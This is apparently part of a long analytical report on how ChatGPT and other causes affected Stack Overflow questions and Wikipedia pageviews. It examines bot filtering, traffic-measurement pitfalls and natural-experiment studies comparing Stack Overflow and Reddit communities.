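Several changes happened around the time of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. On 27 October, Stack Overflow (2022) announced the Ask Wizard, a form that guides people through writing a question. It could have raised the number of questions by making them easier to write, or lowered it by discouraging careless ones. In an interrupted time series with a single break at the end of November, the estimated change would include some of the Ask Wizard's effect.

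In early December 2022, Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT. This probably had little direct effect on the number of questions. On 29 May 2023, the company privately told moderators to stop flagging AI-generated content, and they went on strike in June. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the strike, analysed 2,070 messages and 14 interviews and traced the conflict to years of decisions made without consulting the community. Fewer moderators were deleting posts that summer, which would raise the question count, but users who supported the strike may also have posted less, which would lower it.

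New questions can now go through the Staging Ground, where other users review them and suggest improvements before approving them. Stack Overflow (2025) describes two experiments that failed to significantly raise approval rates or shorten reviews. Questions that are never approved probably don't enter the public count, so it may leave out some people who still try to ask.

Stack Overflow began loosening its rules on content in late 2025. According to its announcement of an experiment with opinion-based questions, readers give these a thumbs up or down instead of a vote, authors earn no reputation, and nobody can mark an answer as accepted. The experiment opened to everyone in February 2026, five days before the company released a test version of a redesigned site.

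Staff considered the experiment a success. Opinion-based questions received about three times as many replies as regular ones, and overall engagement, which combined questions, answers, comments and replies, rose by 16% in a month. The people who asked them were more experienced, with a median reputation of 113 points compared with 11 for people asking about a specific fault. But commenters objected that users would previously have closed most of these posts within an hour, so activity would rise whether or not the posts were valuable. Questions also kept falling under the wider rules, from 2,910 in January 2026 to 1,903 in March and 1,229 in May, according to Huxiu's figures.

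### The company's defence

Stack Overflow doesn't dispute the counts. Its head of community argued in a post of 29 October 2026, "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated", that the counts cover only part of what the company does. The chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had earlier said in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* that "a single Q&A chart" can't capture the business.

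According to the October post, which Slashdot quotes at length, developers report asking more advanced questions. The share of advanced questions may have risen, but their number can hardly have. The site received 969 questions in September 2026, 0.9% of the number asked in November 2022. Even if all 969 were advanced, the site received more advanced questions in November 2022, unless fewer than one in a hundred were advanced then.

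Chandrasekar also offers a commercial defence. He told ITPro that more than 25,000 organisations use Stack Internal, the company's product for sharing knowledge within a business, and that Google Cloud, OpenAI and Microsoft are among its data partners. This is good evidence that the company can survive a collapse in public questions, but it doesn't help the commons much. Anything employees write in Stack Internal stays with their employer, and the data partnerships draw mainly on knowledge that volunteers have already supplied. The income could pay to keep the archive online, but it doesn't replace the people who used to add to it.

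The company also says that its content reaches developers through AI assistants. This is a reasonable objection to measuring use only by visits, but it is not relevant to the fall in contributions.

Chandrasekar proposes reach, trust, attribution and influence as the new measures of value. The only figure he gives ITPro is the number of organisations using Stack Internal, which measures none of these for the public site. Reach through AI systems would be worth knowing, but only the company and its partners could measure it, whereas anyone can check the number of questions.

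The most relevant part of the reply is Stack Overflow for Agents, a separate service the company announced in June 2026. AI coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, use it to share solutions and check each other's. If it works, it could make public some of the knowledge that now stays in private chats. Stack Overflow's question count won't include this knowledge because the service is separate. Even a count that included the service would miss some of it, because agents post reusable plans and short notes on what they have learned more often than questions, according to *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, a PHP Architect podcast episode.

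People have also moved some of their questions to other public sites. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer, told ITPro that he now finds discussions of software problems in GitHub Issues, where users report faults to a project's developers and anyone can read the answers later. The fall in Stack Overflow's question count therefore overstates the total loss of public problem-solving, though it correctly measures the loss to Stack Overflow itself.

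## Counting readers: traffic logs, cookies and bots

Most people who use Stack Overflow or Wikipedia never write anything there, so counts of questions and edits miss most of the sites' use. Traffic figures include these readers but are less reliable, because a visit leaves only a technical trace, from which analysts have to judge whether the visitor was a person or a bot.

### How a visit is counted

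One way to count readers is with an analytics script, a small program in the page that runs in the visitor's browser and reports the visit to a service such as Google Analytics. The script usually stores a cookie, a small file that lets the service recognise the same browser later. Visitors who block the script or refuse the cookie may not be counted. If a site with 1,000 visitors a day starts asking for permission to use the cookie and 30% refuse, it may report only 700 visitors a day, even though the same number still visit.

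The other method uses the server's log. For each request, a server can record the page, the time, the visitor's network address, the page the visitor came from (the referrer) and the user agent, a line of text the browser or program sends to identify itself. People who refuse cookies still appear in the log, but so do bots. *Shy Guys* (Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues, 2026) puts bots at roughly half of all web requests and notes that a growing number disguise their identity. If a site receives 1,000 requests, half of them from bots, and its filter catches 400 of those 500, it reports 600 human requests. With a better filter that catches 450, it reports 550, a fall of 8% without any change in readers.

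Changes to browsers can also affect such a filter. In June 2022, Google's Chrome browser began sending most sites a shorter user agent, with part of the version number replaced by zeros. Around the same time, the filter on Wikipedia's servers began classifying more traffic as automated, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikimedia's engineers track their work. The filter uses the user agent to tell visitors apart, so several people with identical user agents may have looked like one busy program. The engineers couldn't verify how much the change contributed, because the Wikimedia Foundation deletes its detailed logs after 90 days.

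### Stack Overflow's traffic in 2023

In the summer of 2023, Ayhan Fuat Çelik, a machine learning engineer, published charts titled *The fall of Stack Overflow*. The data came from a company analytics page open only to users with more than 25,000 reputation points. Çelik put the traffic loss at about 50%. Gergely, in *Are reports of StackOverflow's fall greatly exaggerated?*, put it at 35% after accounting for a change in Google Analytics.

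Stack Overflow (2023) replied that both figures were wrong. In May 2022, the company had reclassified its Google Analytics cookie for privacy reasons, after which the service reported the activity of fewer visitors. In September 2022, the company moved to Google Analytics 4 and turned on a setting that models some of the traffic. Nobody updated the page for high-reputation users, so the charts used deprecated data. By the company's count, traffic in 2023 was averaging about 5% below 2022. The fall in April was larger, about 14%, which the company thought was probably due to developers trying GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March.

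A cookie change can produce a false drop. This one came six months before ChatGPT's release, so anyone who compared early 2022 with 2023 could easily have blamed the chatbot for the drop. But outsiders can't check the 5% either, because the company didn't explain how it made the months before the two changes comparable with the months after.

It also told Gergely that traffic from search engines was down 14% from a year earlier. That drop would produce a 5% loss overall only if search engines had sent about 36% of the traffic and visits from elsewhere held steady. If search engines had sent more, either other traffic grew or the two figures cover different periods.

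A user with 64,000 reputation points made the main counter-argument in a comment below the company's statement. Questions, answers and votes are counted from the site's own database, so cookies cannot affect the totals. By this user's reading, questions and answers had fallen by more than 70% since May 2020, and upvotes and accepted answers by 60% to 80%. May 2020 was a pandemic peak, but the falls were only about 10 percentage points smaller when measured from June 2019.

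These figures are compatible with the 5%, because a site can lose most of its questions but hardly any visits if people keep arriving from search engines to read old answers. The company's traffic figure, even if correct, therefore gave little reassurance about contributions. Gergely also found the drop in questions and upvotes more worrying than the drop in traffic.

Another commenter reported earning about 75 reputation points a month for years from upvotes on old posts, but barely half that in 2023. Since people have to read a post to upvote it, this suggests that readership had fallen by more than 5%. But this is one person's account, and old posts also get fewer upvotes as they go out of date.

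### How Wikipedia separates people from programs

The Wikimedia Foundation counts pageviews from its server logs and sorts them into three classes. According to Wikimedia's documentation, a request from a program that identifies itself as a bot is "spider" traffic, and a request that matches a set of rules about suspicious behaviour is "automated". Everything else is "user" traffic, which most reports call human, although it includes any undeclared bot that the rules fail to detect.

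Wikimedia introduced the automated class on 1 May 2020, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update regular reporting to reflect break-out of "automated" traffic*. Until then, crawlers that didn't identify themselves counted as users. When the engineers planned the new class, bots officially made up about 20% of requests, but the engineers estimated that the true share was as much as 5–8% higher, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Any series of human pageviews that spans May 2020 may therefore mix two definitions.

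Outsiders can download the resulting counts but can't fully reproduce them. The Foundation withholds some of its detection methods, presumably because crawlers could adapt to them. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Work on client-side Bot Detection*, a Foundation engineer working on detection inside the browser joked about the need to avoid saying too much about it.

### The load from crawlers

According to the Foundation's figures from 2025, bots made 35% of pageviews but caused 65% of the most expensive traffic. Per pageview, they caused about 3.4 times as much of that traffic as people did. Petrillo and Müller explain the difference in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. Readers tend to want the same popular pages, so the Foundation keeps copies in five caching centres around the world and serves most readers from there. Crawlers follow every link, so they also request pages that hardly anyone reads,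 and those requests go through to the main data centres.

The Wikimedia Foundation's bandwidth use rose by 50% from January 2024, mostly because of bots. The Foundation discovered the bots' share of the costs while moving some of its systems. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, reported that only a fraction of the expensive traffic ran the JavaScript in the pages, as an ordinary browser would.

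These figures measure the burden on the commons but don't show whether people are reading less. Bots' share of traffic can rise because they request more pages while the number of readers stays the same. Crawlers may also bring in few readers. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the Foundation's board, cites a figure from the internet company Cloudflare that Anthropic's crawlers fetch nearly 50,000 pages for each visitor Anthropic sends back to a website.

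### The Brazilian surge of 2025

In May 2025, Wikimedia's sites recorded 1.5 billion pageviews from Brazil that were classified as human, up from 275 million a year earlier, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *NEW BUG REPORT* (2025). The logs indicated about 300 million devices, more than Brazil's population. Most of the traffic had no referrer, and the devices arrived without cookies. The increase was large enough to affect the worldwide count of human pageviews, which was 9% higher than a year earlier.

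The filter missed this traffic partly because of the order in which it applied its rules. It first classified any visitor with fewer than 10 pageviews in a given period as a person, without checking anything else. A program that opened eight pages in ten seconds, a rate of 48 a minute, therefore never reached a later rule that would have caught visitors opening more than 30 pages a minute. The traffic also came from many network addresses under many user agents, so one operation looked like many people who each read a few pages.

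The engineers could identify the programs better by what they requested. A crawler that follows every link soon reaches Wikipedia's "diff" pages, which show the changes between two versions of an article. Readers sometimes open these too, so the engineers looked for many apparently different visitors requesting diffs of the same article within a short time, and classified the addresses behind those requests as automated. In a trial on the traffic of 25 May 2025, near the peak, this removed about 85% of supposedly human pageviews and left roughly the normal level. On 12 April, an ordinary day, it removed 3–4%.

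The engineers adopted improved rules and used them to reprocess the data from 21 March to 31 August 2025, which turned the apparent rise into a fall. In October, the Foundation reported that human pageviews were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024 (Seets, Lieb and Smith, *Wikipedia at 25*, Pew Research Center, 2026). The Foundation attributed the fall to generative AI and AI search summaries.

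### Whether the 8% compares like with like

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Backfill datasets affected by automated traffic detection issues* lists every table that the engineers recalculated, and the work covers only 2025, from March at the earliest. Recounting 2024 in the same way would have required detailed logs that the Foundation had already deleted. It had extended its usual 90-day retention limit to 180 days for the investigation, but one table still lost its data for the first days of April 2025 before the engineers reached it. The 8% therefore compares a 2025 figure under the new rules with a 2024 figure under the old ones.

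How much this matters depends on how many of the pageviews counted as human in each year came from programs. In each invented case below, the site reports 100 human pageviews for 2024 and 92 for 2025, a fall of 8%.

| Hidden programs in 2024 | Hidden programs in 2025 | People in 2024 | People in 2025 | True fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 92 | 8% |
| 4 | 0 | 96 | 92 | 4% |
| 4 | 4 | 96 | 88 | 8% |
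| 0 | 4 | 100 | 88 | 12% |

If 4 of every 100 pageviews counted as human in 2024 came from programs, and the new rules filtered out all such programs in 2025, the true fall in human pageviews would be about half the reported 8%. If as many pageviews from programs went undetected in 2025 as in 2024, the 8% would be about right. If more went undetected because crawlers had become harder to detect, 8% would understate the fall.

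The trial on 12 April gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. If 3–4% of the pageviews counted as human in 2024 also came from programs that the new rules would have caught, the like-for-like fall would be about 4–5%. But the trial seems to have used only Brazilian traffic, where the bots had been increasing since January 2025, so the share in 2024 may have been smaller. The engineers kept refining the rules to avoid misclassifying real readers, but any they still misclassified would be missing only from the 2025 figure, which would exaggerate the fall.

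The old rules also missed automated traffic in other incidents. The engineers had seen a surge from Singapore before the Brazilian one. In a case described on Wikimedia Phabricator, requests from the Netherlands, Belgium and Singapore all appeared to come from Chrome on desktop computers, and the filter recognised only a minority as automated.

A count that doesn't depend on these rules offers a partial check. Movement Insights, the Foundation's team for such statistics, publishes average monthly pageviews for all Wikimedia sites, excluding only programs that identify themselves. The average fell 7%, from 19.4 billion in the year to June 2024 to 18.0 billion in the year to June 2025, even though the Brazilian surge added to the later figure. Reclassifying requests from "user" to "automated" can't have caused this fall, because the count includes both. However, it includes disguised crawlers,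 so part of the fall could be due to fewer of them in the later year.

On this evidence, human pageviews probably did fall between 2024 and 2025. The estimated decline is 8%, but that figure could be off by several percentage points.

### Another surge and the figures for 2026

The new rules worked only briefly. In November 2025, human pageviews from Vietnam rose by about 260% and those from Hong Kong and the Philippines more than doubled, while traffic from most other large countries looked normal. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Inflated user traffic since November 2025* (2025) traces most of the Vietnamese traffic on the busiest day to an internet provider known for supplying scrapers with household network addresses. The inflation was still visible in January 2026.

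Editors of smaller Wikipedia editions also reported a jump in traffic to many editions written in the Latin alphabet, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sudden traffic increase on 1 November 2025*. One complained that the Foundation's public statistics were no longer a reliable source of pageview data.

The Foundation's engineers responded with a list of technical fingerprints, which describe how a program sets up its connection and formats its requests. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the filter began using the list on 7 April 2026, and the engineers had started planning a recount of the affected data a week earlier. Ten days later, an outage left several days without pageview data, which the engineers then began to restore (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026). A figure for the winter of 2025–26 may therefore depend on when someone downloaded it, as recent question counts do on Stack Overflow.

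The Wikimedia Foundation nevertheless regards the decline as lasting. In its draft annual plan for 2026–27, published in April, the Foundation (2026) reports declines in pageviews and in visits from Google, along with unprecedented increases in bot traffic, and calls this "not a temporary phenomenon, but a structural shift". According to a guide in The Signpost (2026), one of the plan's targets is to keep the drop in pageviews from Google below 10% by the end of December 2026, which implies that the Foundation expects further losses.

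### Ten years of pageviews

Seets and colleagues counted 1.9 trillion human views of Wikipedia articles between December 2015 and December 2025, or about 508 million a day. English articles received 49% of these views. Bots added more than 88 billion views in 2025.

Whether reading has grown or shrunk over the decade depends on which pageviews count as reading. Henner counts pageviews on all Wikimedia sites, excluding known bots, while Movement Insights excludes only programs that identify themselves.

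| Count | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henner, per year | 194 billion | 177 billion | −9% |
| Movement Insights, monthly average for the year to June | 16.0 billion | 18.0 billion | +12.5% |

The two counts nearly agree for 2016, since 194 billion a year is 16.2 billion a month. But the Foundation didn't yet separate disguised programs from people in 2016, and by 2025 it did. Henner's count therefore leaves out traffic that the 2016 figure apparently still includes. The engineers' estimate from before the 2020 change allows a rough correction. If bots made up 25–28% of requests in 2016 instead of 20%, people viewed between 175 and 182 billion pages that year, and human pageviews hardly changed over the decade. The estimate may not fit 2016 well, but it makes the 9% decline doubtful.

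Henner argues more broadly that Wikipedia failed to grow with the internet, whose users increased from 3.3 billion to 6.0 billion. Had pageviews kept pace, they would have reached 355 billion in 2025. This argument holds under any plausible correction for bots, but it doesn't show that Wikipedia lost readers. Many of the new users live in countries whose languages have small Wikipedia editions, and China has blocked Wikipedia on the mainland since 2019.

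Outside estimates suggest a steeper recent fall. Henner cites an estimate from Similarweb, a web traffic company, that monthly visits fell by 1.1 billion, or 23%, between 2022 and 2025. A visit can include several pageviews, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the Foundation's. Movement Insights' average rose from 16.8 to 18.0 billion over roughly the same period, but it includes disguised bots, so an increase in crawlers could have hidden a loss of readers.

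### Social video, phones and search

Henner doubts that AI summaries are the main reason for the decline and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". Henner thinks younger people scroll through short content instead of searching for articles. Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026) also treats social media separately from search engines and AI, and describes a gap between Wikipedia's text and the video that people now watch.

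Generational change could reasonably explain slow growth since 2016, but it is a weaker explanation for a sudden fall, because the mix of readers' ages changes little in a year. If the true fall between 2024 and 2025 was 4% rather than 8%, though, a gradual shift to video could account for more of it. Pageview counts don't record readers' ages, so they provide no direct test of Henner's claim about younger people.

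Readers have also shifted to mobile devices, which accounted for 62% of traffic in 2016 and 74% in 2025, according to Henner, who adds that mobile users have shorter sessions. If those shares apply to pageviews, mobile views rose from about 120 to 131 billion while desktop views fell from about 74 to 46 billion, so the whole decline in Henner's count was on desktop computers. Some of the lost views may have come from disguised bots, which often pose as desktop browsers.

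The move to phones is also too slow to explain much of the fall in 2025. The mobile share grew by about 1.3 percentage points a year. Even if people viewed half as many pages after switching to a phone, that would cut pageviews by less than 1% a year.

News affects page views much more on single days than over longer periods. The English article on the American activist Charlie Kirk received nearly 15 million views on 10 September 2025, the day he was killed, equal to about 6% of the whole English edition's average daily total. The article's 39 million views that month equalled about 0.5% of the edition's typical monthly total.

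Changes in search are the most direct alternative explanation to AI for falling traffic, and the hardest to separate from it. Google was already showing extracts from Wikipedia above or beside its results before it added AI Overviews, and it regularly changes how it ranks pages. A fall in visits from Google combines all of these effects.

Disguised bots seem to distort the number of readers who arrive from Google much less than they distort the total. Most of the suspicious traffic in May 2025 had no referrer, and in November views without a referrer rose by 30% while the other categories looked normal. Visits from Google have also been falling, which is better evidence of a real loss of readers than the 8% fall alone.

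In 2026, the Foundation's analysts also began tracking how often Wikipedia appears in Google's results, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Monitor and investigate movement trends*. If Wikipedia appears as often as before but gets fewer clicks, searchers may be finding their answers on the results page. If it appears less often, Google may be ranking it lower or people may be searching less, perhaps because they ask a chatbot instead. The analysts found inconsistencies in these counts because Google can count appearances either by page or for the whole site. Two Wikipedia articles in one list of results count as two appearances by page but only one for the site.

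## Natural experiments on question-and-answer sites

Questions and pageviews can fall for several reasons at once. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, researchers have treated its release as a natural experiment, an event they didn't arrange but that affected some groups more than others. Most of these studies use data that ends between March and May 2023, so they measure the effect of an early chatbot that many people had yet to try.

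### Before and after the release

The simplest approach is to compare activity before and after ChatGPT's release. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024) did this for Stack Overflow in *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*, using five months on each side. Answers fell by 22%, from 543,533 to 425,391, comments by 19% and questions by 14%. The difference in daily numbers was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that ChatGPT's introduction led to the decline.

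The test shows only that the two periods differ. The number of questions on Stack Overflow was already falling by about 15% a year, and that trend alone would make one five-month period 6–7% lower than the one before it. The periods also cover different seasons, July to November and December to April, so the design can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the trend or the seasons.

In the same data, the share of questions with an answer fell from 63% to 57%, while the number of questions also fell. In Sun's model, a fall in both means that the volunteers who answer questions are leaving, as well as the people who ask them. But this is only a hint, because the comparison has the same weaknesses, and Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers in December 2022 also removed some answers from the later period.

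### Comparison with other sites

The most widely cited estimate comes from *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), which uses four other question-and-answer sites to work out what would have happened to Stack Overflow without ChatGPT. Two cover programming, the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two are Mathematics, for university-level questions, and MathOverflow, for research. The free version of ChatGPT was a poor substitute for these, since it scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams.

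The researchers counted each site's posts, meaning questions and answers together, for every week from January 2022 to May 2023. They then fitted this regression:

log(Posts) = α + λ + β × Treated + ε

- α is a constant for each site, which allows for Stack Overflow being much larger than the others.
- λ is a constant for each week, which removes anything that affects all five sites equally, such as Christmas.
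- Treated is 1 for Stack Overflow from the week of ChatGPT's release onwards, and 0 in every other case.
- β is the change at Stack Overflow that remains after these adjustments.
- ε is the variation that the other terms leave unexplained.

This extends the subtraction from the example of sites A and B to more sites and weeks. Site A fell to 0.7 of its starting level and site B to 0.9 of its own. The logarithm of 0.7 minus the logarithm of 0.9 is −0.251, so site A's loss as a share of the counterfactual is 1 − e^−0.251, or 22%.

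For Stack Overflow, β was estimated at −0.163, a loss of 15%. The standard error was 0.058, so the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) was roughly 5% to 24%. The size of the effect was therefore quite uncertain, even though the data were a complete count of posts.

A second version of the regression estimates a separate effect for each week, relative to the week before the release. The estimates for earlier weeks are used to check whether the sites had followed similar trends, and the later ones show how the effect developed. A steady decline began about eight weeks after the release, and the estimated loss levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023.

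The 15% and 25% figures therefore measure the same decline. The 15% is an average over the whole period after the release, including the first weeks when few people used ChatGPT, while the 25% is the decline at the end of that period. If the loss had grown evenly from zero to 25% over 22 weeks and stayed there for three more, the average would have been 14%.

The July 2023 preprint (an early public draft) by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also contains both figures, reporting a coefficient of −0.170, or a 15.6% decrease, that grew to around 25%. The finding hardly changed between versions, but the preprint's abstract leads with the average, rounded to 16%, while the published abstract leads with the 25%.

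The preprint's regression used data from 2019 onwards and gave each site its own straight-line trend, whereas the main regression in the published article has no such trends. If Stack Overflow had already been shrinking faster than the other sites for years, the regression without trends would show a loss even if ChatGPT had no effect. The two estimates are almost identical, so a steady difference in trend is unlikely to explain the loss.

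The evidence is weaker for questions alone, which fell by an estimated 10%, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The larger 25% fall in posts also includes answers, which fell partly because there were fewer questions to answer, so applying that figure to monthly question counts is a mistake.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their 25% estimate a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably reduced posting at the comparison sites too, and AI-written posts on Stack Overflow could have hidden part of the loss. Both arguments are sound, but they only explain why the estimate might be too low. If something else reduced posting at Stack Overflow and not at the other sites, such as a change in its own policies, the true effect could be smaller than 25%. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also disrupted one comparison site during the period before ChatGPT's release, though the researchers found similar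 results without the Russian and Chinese sites.

Differences between programming languages are further evidence that ChatGPT was a cause of the decline. The researchers estimated how the trend in posts changed for 69 languages and other programming tags. Those with more projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, tended to lose more posts (a correlation of −0.45). Python and JavaScript were among the worst affected. ChatGPT had more public code to learn from in these languages, so it should have been a better substitute for human answers. A general change in Stack Overflow's moderation wouldn't obviously produce the same pattern, although it might if popular languages attract more beginners and strict moderation deters beginners most.

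### Comparisons within Stack Overflow

Another way to construct a counterfactual is to compare Stack Overflow with itself a year earlier. In *The Consequences of Generative AI for UGC and Online Community Engagement*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2023) counted questions on the site's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to March 2023. Their comparison group was the same topics from October 2021 to March 2022, with 30 November 2021 as the dividing date.

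In an invented example, a topic received 1,000 questions a week in the autumn of 2021 and 950 that winter, a fall of 5%. A year later it received 850 in the autumn and 680 in the winter, a fall of 20%. If questions had fallen by 5% again, the topic would have received about 808 a week in the second winter, so the estimated effect is a loss of 16%.

This design removes seasonal effects. It also removes a steady decline, which lowers each winter's figure relative to the preceding autumn's by the same proportion. It doesn't remove a decline that was speeding up, or the effects of anything else new in late 2022.

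Burtch and colleagues have given different estimates of the loss. They estimated about 18% over four months in their 2023 working paper, about 15% in slides for a 2024 talk, and "more than 10%" by late March 2023 in their column in Communications of the ACM. They also reported a loss of roughly 20 questions per topic per week in the working paper, but about 150 in the slides. These two figures would nearly agree if the first was actually per day.

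*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), the article they eventually published, again found that the losses differed by topic. Questions about Python, CSS and pandas, a Python library for handling data, fell heavily, while those about Amazon Web Services, Docker and Microsoft Azure hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the second group involves details of a company's own systems, which ChatGPT would not have seen in training.

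They also estimated the effect on visits with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other websites chosen to track Stack Overflow's traffic before the release. After the release, Stack Overflow received about 1 million fewer visits a day than predicted, or about 12%. The company acknowledged a similar fall of 14% for April 2023, but compared with the previous year.

Burtch and colleagues ran the same analysis on discussion communities on Reddit about the same programming topics and found no decline. They attribute this to Reddit's "social fabric": people go there partly for each other's company, which a chatbot replaces less well than it replaces technical answers. They didn't test this explanation against others. People who left Stack Overflow may have moved to Reddit and made up for losses there, or some of Stack Overflow's decline may have had causes that didn't affect Reddit.

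A third group changed its estimate much more between versions. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer*, reported that ChatGPT's release reduced questions on Stack Overflow by 2.6% on average. The later journal version, *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (2026), puts the average at 14.09% and the loss by May 2023 at 27.88%. Its comparison group also comes from within Stack Overflow, which controls for site-wide changes such as new rules, but ChatGPT may well have reduced questions in that group too.

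The revised figures are close to the 15% and 25% from the comparison with other sites. That agreement is reassuring, but one team's estimate for the same event on the same site changed fivefold, which shows how strongly an estimate can depend on the study's design. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), which adjusts for topic and general trends over time, also finds that contributions shrank.

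### Informational communities on Reddit

Studies of Reddit disagree even about whether posting fell. *The Impact of ChatGPT on People's Engagement with Online Advice Communities* (Gao and Hahn, 2025) found 0.227 fewer posts a day per 10,000 members across 17 communities where people seek advice on subjects such as health and careers. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) describe this as a fall of 8.3%, but they reached the opposite conclusion in their own study, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*.

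Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 informational communities with 90 hobby communities on Reddit over the same months. People in the informational communities, such as r/legaladvice, r/techsupport and r/learnpython, ask for facts or procedures that a chatbot could supply. Hobby communities, such as r/knitting and r/houseplants, consist mostly of projects, photographs and conversation. The researchers assigned communities to groups before calculating any results, and kept only those with a continuous record of posts since before 2018.

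Their regression has the same form as the one for Stack Overflow, with communities in place of sites and months in place of weeks. It compares December 2021–May 2022 with December 2022–May 2023 and leaves out the months between. Comparing the same calendar months removes seasonal swings.

Posts to informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to hobby communities. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%, so it excludes the 8.3% fall and the much larger falls reported for Stack Overflow. The only published estimate inside the interval is the 2.6% fall from the early version of the Xue study. The estimate stayed positive whichever community the researchers removed.

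### Testing the method on dates before ChatGPT

A placebo date is a pretend launch date before the real one. ChatGPT can't have had any effect then, so if the regression shows one, the groups must have been diverging for other reasons. Ibrahim and Zaki repeated their analysis at 66 placebo dates, using data from 2017 onwards. They did this for informational communities, 29 support communities and six curiosity communities. People discuss problems such as grief and divorce in the support communities, and ask questions for fun in curiosity communities such as r/explainlikeimfive.

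| Community type | Change at ChatGPT's launch | Average at placebo dates | Range at placebo dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | +5.1% | −0.4% | −12.5% to +9.7% |
| Support | −1.8% | +11.0% | −17.1% to +27.4% |
| Curiosity | −18.3% | −17.9% | −24.8% to −10.2% |

Posts in the curiosity communities had been falling by about 18% a year relative to the hobby communities since long before ChatGPT. After the launch, they fell by 18.3% on the same measure, which differs from the earlier trend by less than one percentage point. The p-value of 0.002 means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, but the earlier trend could explain it. The fall is therefore not strong evidence of substitution, even though these are the questions a chatbot should replace most easily.

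A low p-value can't prevent the error of attributing the difference between the groups to ChatGPT. It measures only whether the difference is larger than random variation would produce, and this difference was real. However, the study doesn't establish that ChatGPT had no effect on curiosity communities. It included only six of them, so it could have missed an additional fall of less than about 9%.

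For informational communities, the placebo estimates average close to zero, which supports using hobby communities as the comparison group, but individual years varied considerably. In the most favourable placebo year, informational communities gained 9.7% on hobby communities. If they would have gained as much in 2023 without ChatGPT, the observed rise of 5.1% would mean that ChatGPT reduced posting by about 4%. The 3.4% limit is therefore slightly too tight, but even with this allowance for drift, the estimated reduction is well below 8.3%.

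The pandemic could also bias the results. Many people took up hobbies during the lockdowns, and if they were losing interest by early 2023, informational communities would look better by comparison. Placebo dates can't fully rule this out because no earlier year followed a pandemic.

The support communities had gained an average of 11% a year on the hobby communities, and then fell by 1.8% after the launch. Their placebo estimates vary so widely that the launch figure is not unusual. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore draw no conclusion about whether informational or support communities lost more.

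### Whether AI-written posts hid a decline

If AI-written posts replaced human ones, the number of posts could stay steady even as people left. Ibrahim and Zaki tested this by comparing text from January 2021 to November 2022 with text from January 2024 to November 2025. They used Fast-DetectGPT, a program that scores how closely the words in a text match those a language model would produce. A higher score means the text looks more machine-written.

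Such detectors often misjudge individual texts and are known to be biased against non-native English speakers, so the researchers never labelled a post as human or AI-written. They averaged the scores for each community and applied the same difference-in-differences as before. If the detector always scores one community's writers too high, the error is present in both periods and cancels out.

To convert scores into a share of posts, the researchers gave four language models the titles of 300 real posts from before ChatGPT and had each model write matching posts. GPT-4o's posts scored 2.48 units above human ones on average, and those by GLM-5.2, a 2026 model that was the hardest to detect, scored 1.56 units above. Across 274,411 real posts, the average score in informational communities rose by 0.053 units relative to hobby communities. Dividing 0.053 by 2.48 gives 2.1%, and by 1.56 gives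 3.4%. The AI-written share of posts therefore grew by an estimated two to three percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby communities.

That share would have to be about 5.1 points for the confidence interval on posting to include the 8.3% fall. All four estimates are below that, but only the calibration with GPT-4o excludes 5.1 points after allowing for sampling error. For GLM-5.2, the upper limit is 6.5 points. Among posts of at least 500 characters, the estimates run from 3.5 to 5.6 points.

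Even two or three points may be too many, because posts in both groups looked less machine-like in 2024–25 than before ChatGPT. The relative increase arose because the scores of hobby communities fell further. A change in how people write about their hobbies could produce that difference without any AI-written posts.

The test is less informative about comments, because Fast-DetectGPT could detect those written by GPT-4o but not those by the other three models. The researchers added a second detector, Binoculars, which could also detect comments by Claude Sonnet 4, and found no relative increase across 223,775 comments. Comments written with the other two models could have accumulated undetected.

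In the same later period, after more people had adopted chatbots, posts to informational communities were 24% higher than in 2021–22, relative to hobby communities. Ibrahim and Zaki don't treat this rise as an effect of ChatGPT, because Reddit had meanwhile signed a licensing deal with Google, and Google had introduced AI Overviews, which may send readers to Reddit as well as keep them away. But the rise is still some evidence about the effect of chatbots, because if they had reduced posts by 8.3%, other causes would have had to increase posts by about a third to produce it.

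### What the Reddit result implies for Stack Overflow

The studies differ in what they compare and what they count:

| Study | Comparison group | What it counts | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Four other sites, same weeks | Questions and answers | −15% |
| Burtch and colleagues | Same Stack Overflow topics, a year earlier | Questions | −10% to −18%, depending on the version |
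| *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* | Within Stack Overflow | Questions | −14% |
| Gao and Hahn | Same Reddit communities, a year earlier | Posts | −8% |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | Reddit hobby communities, same months | Posts | +5% |

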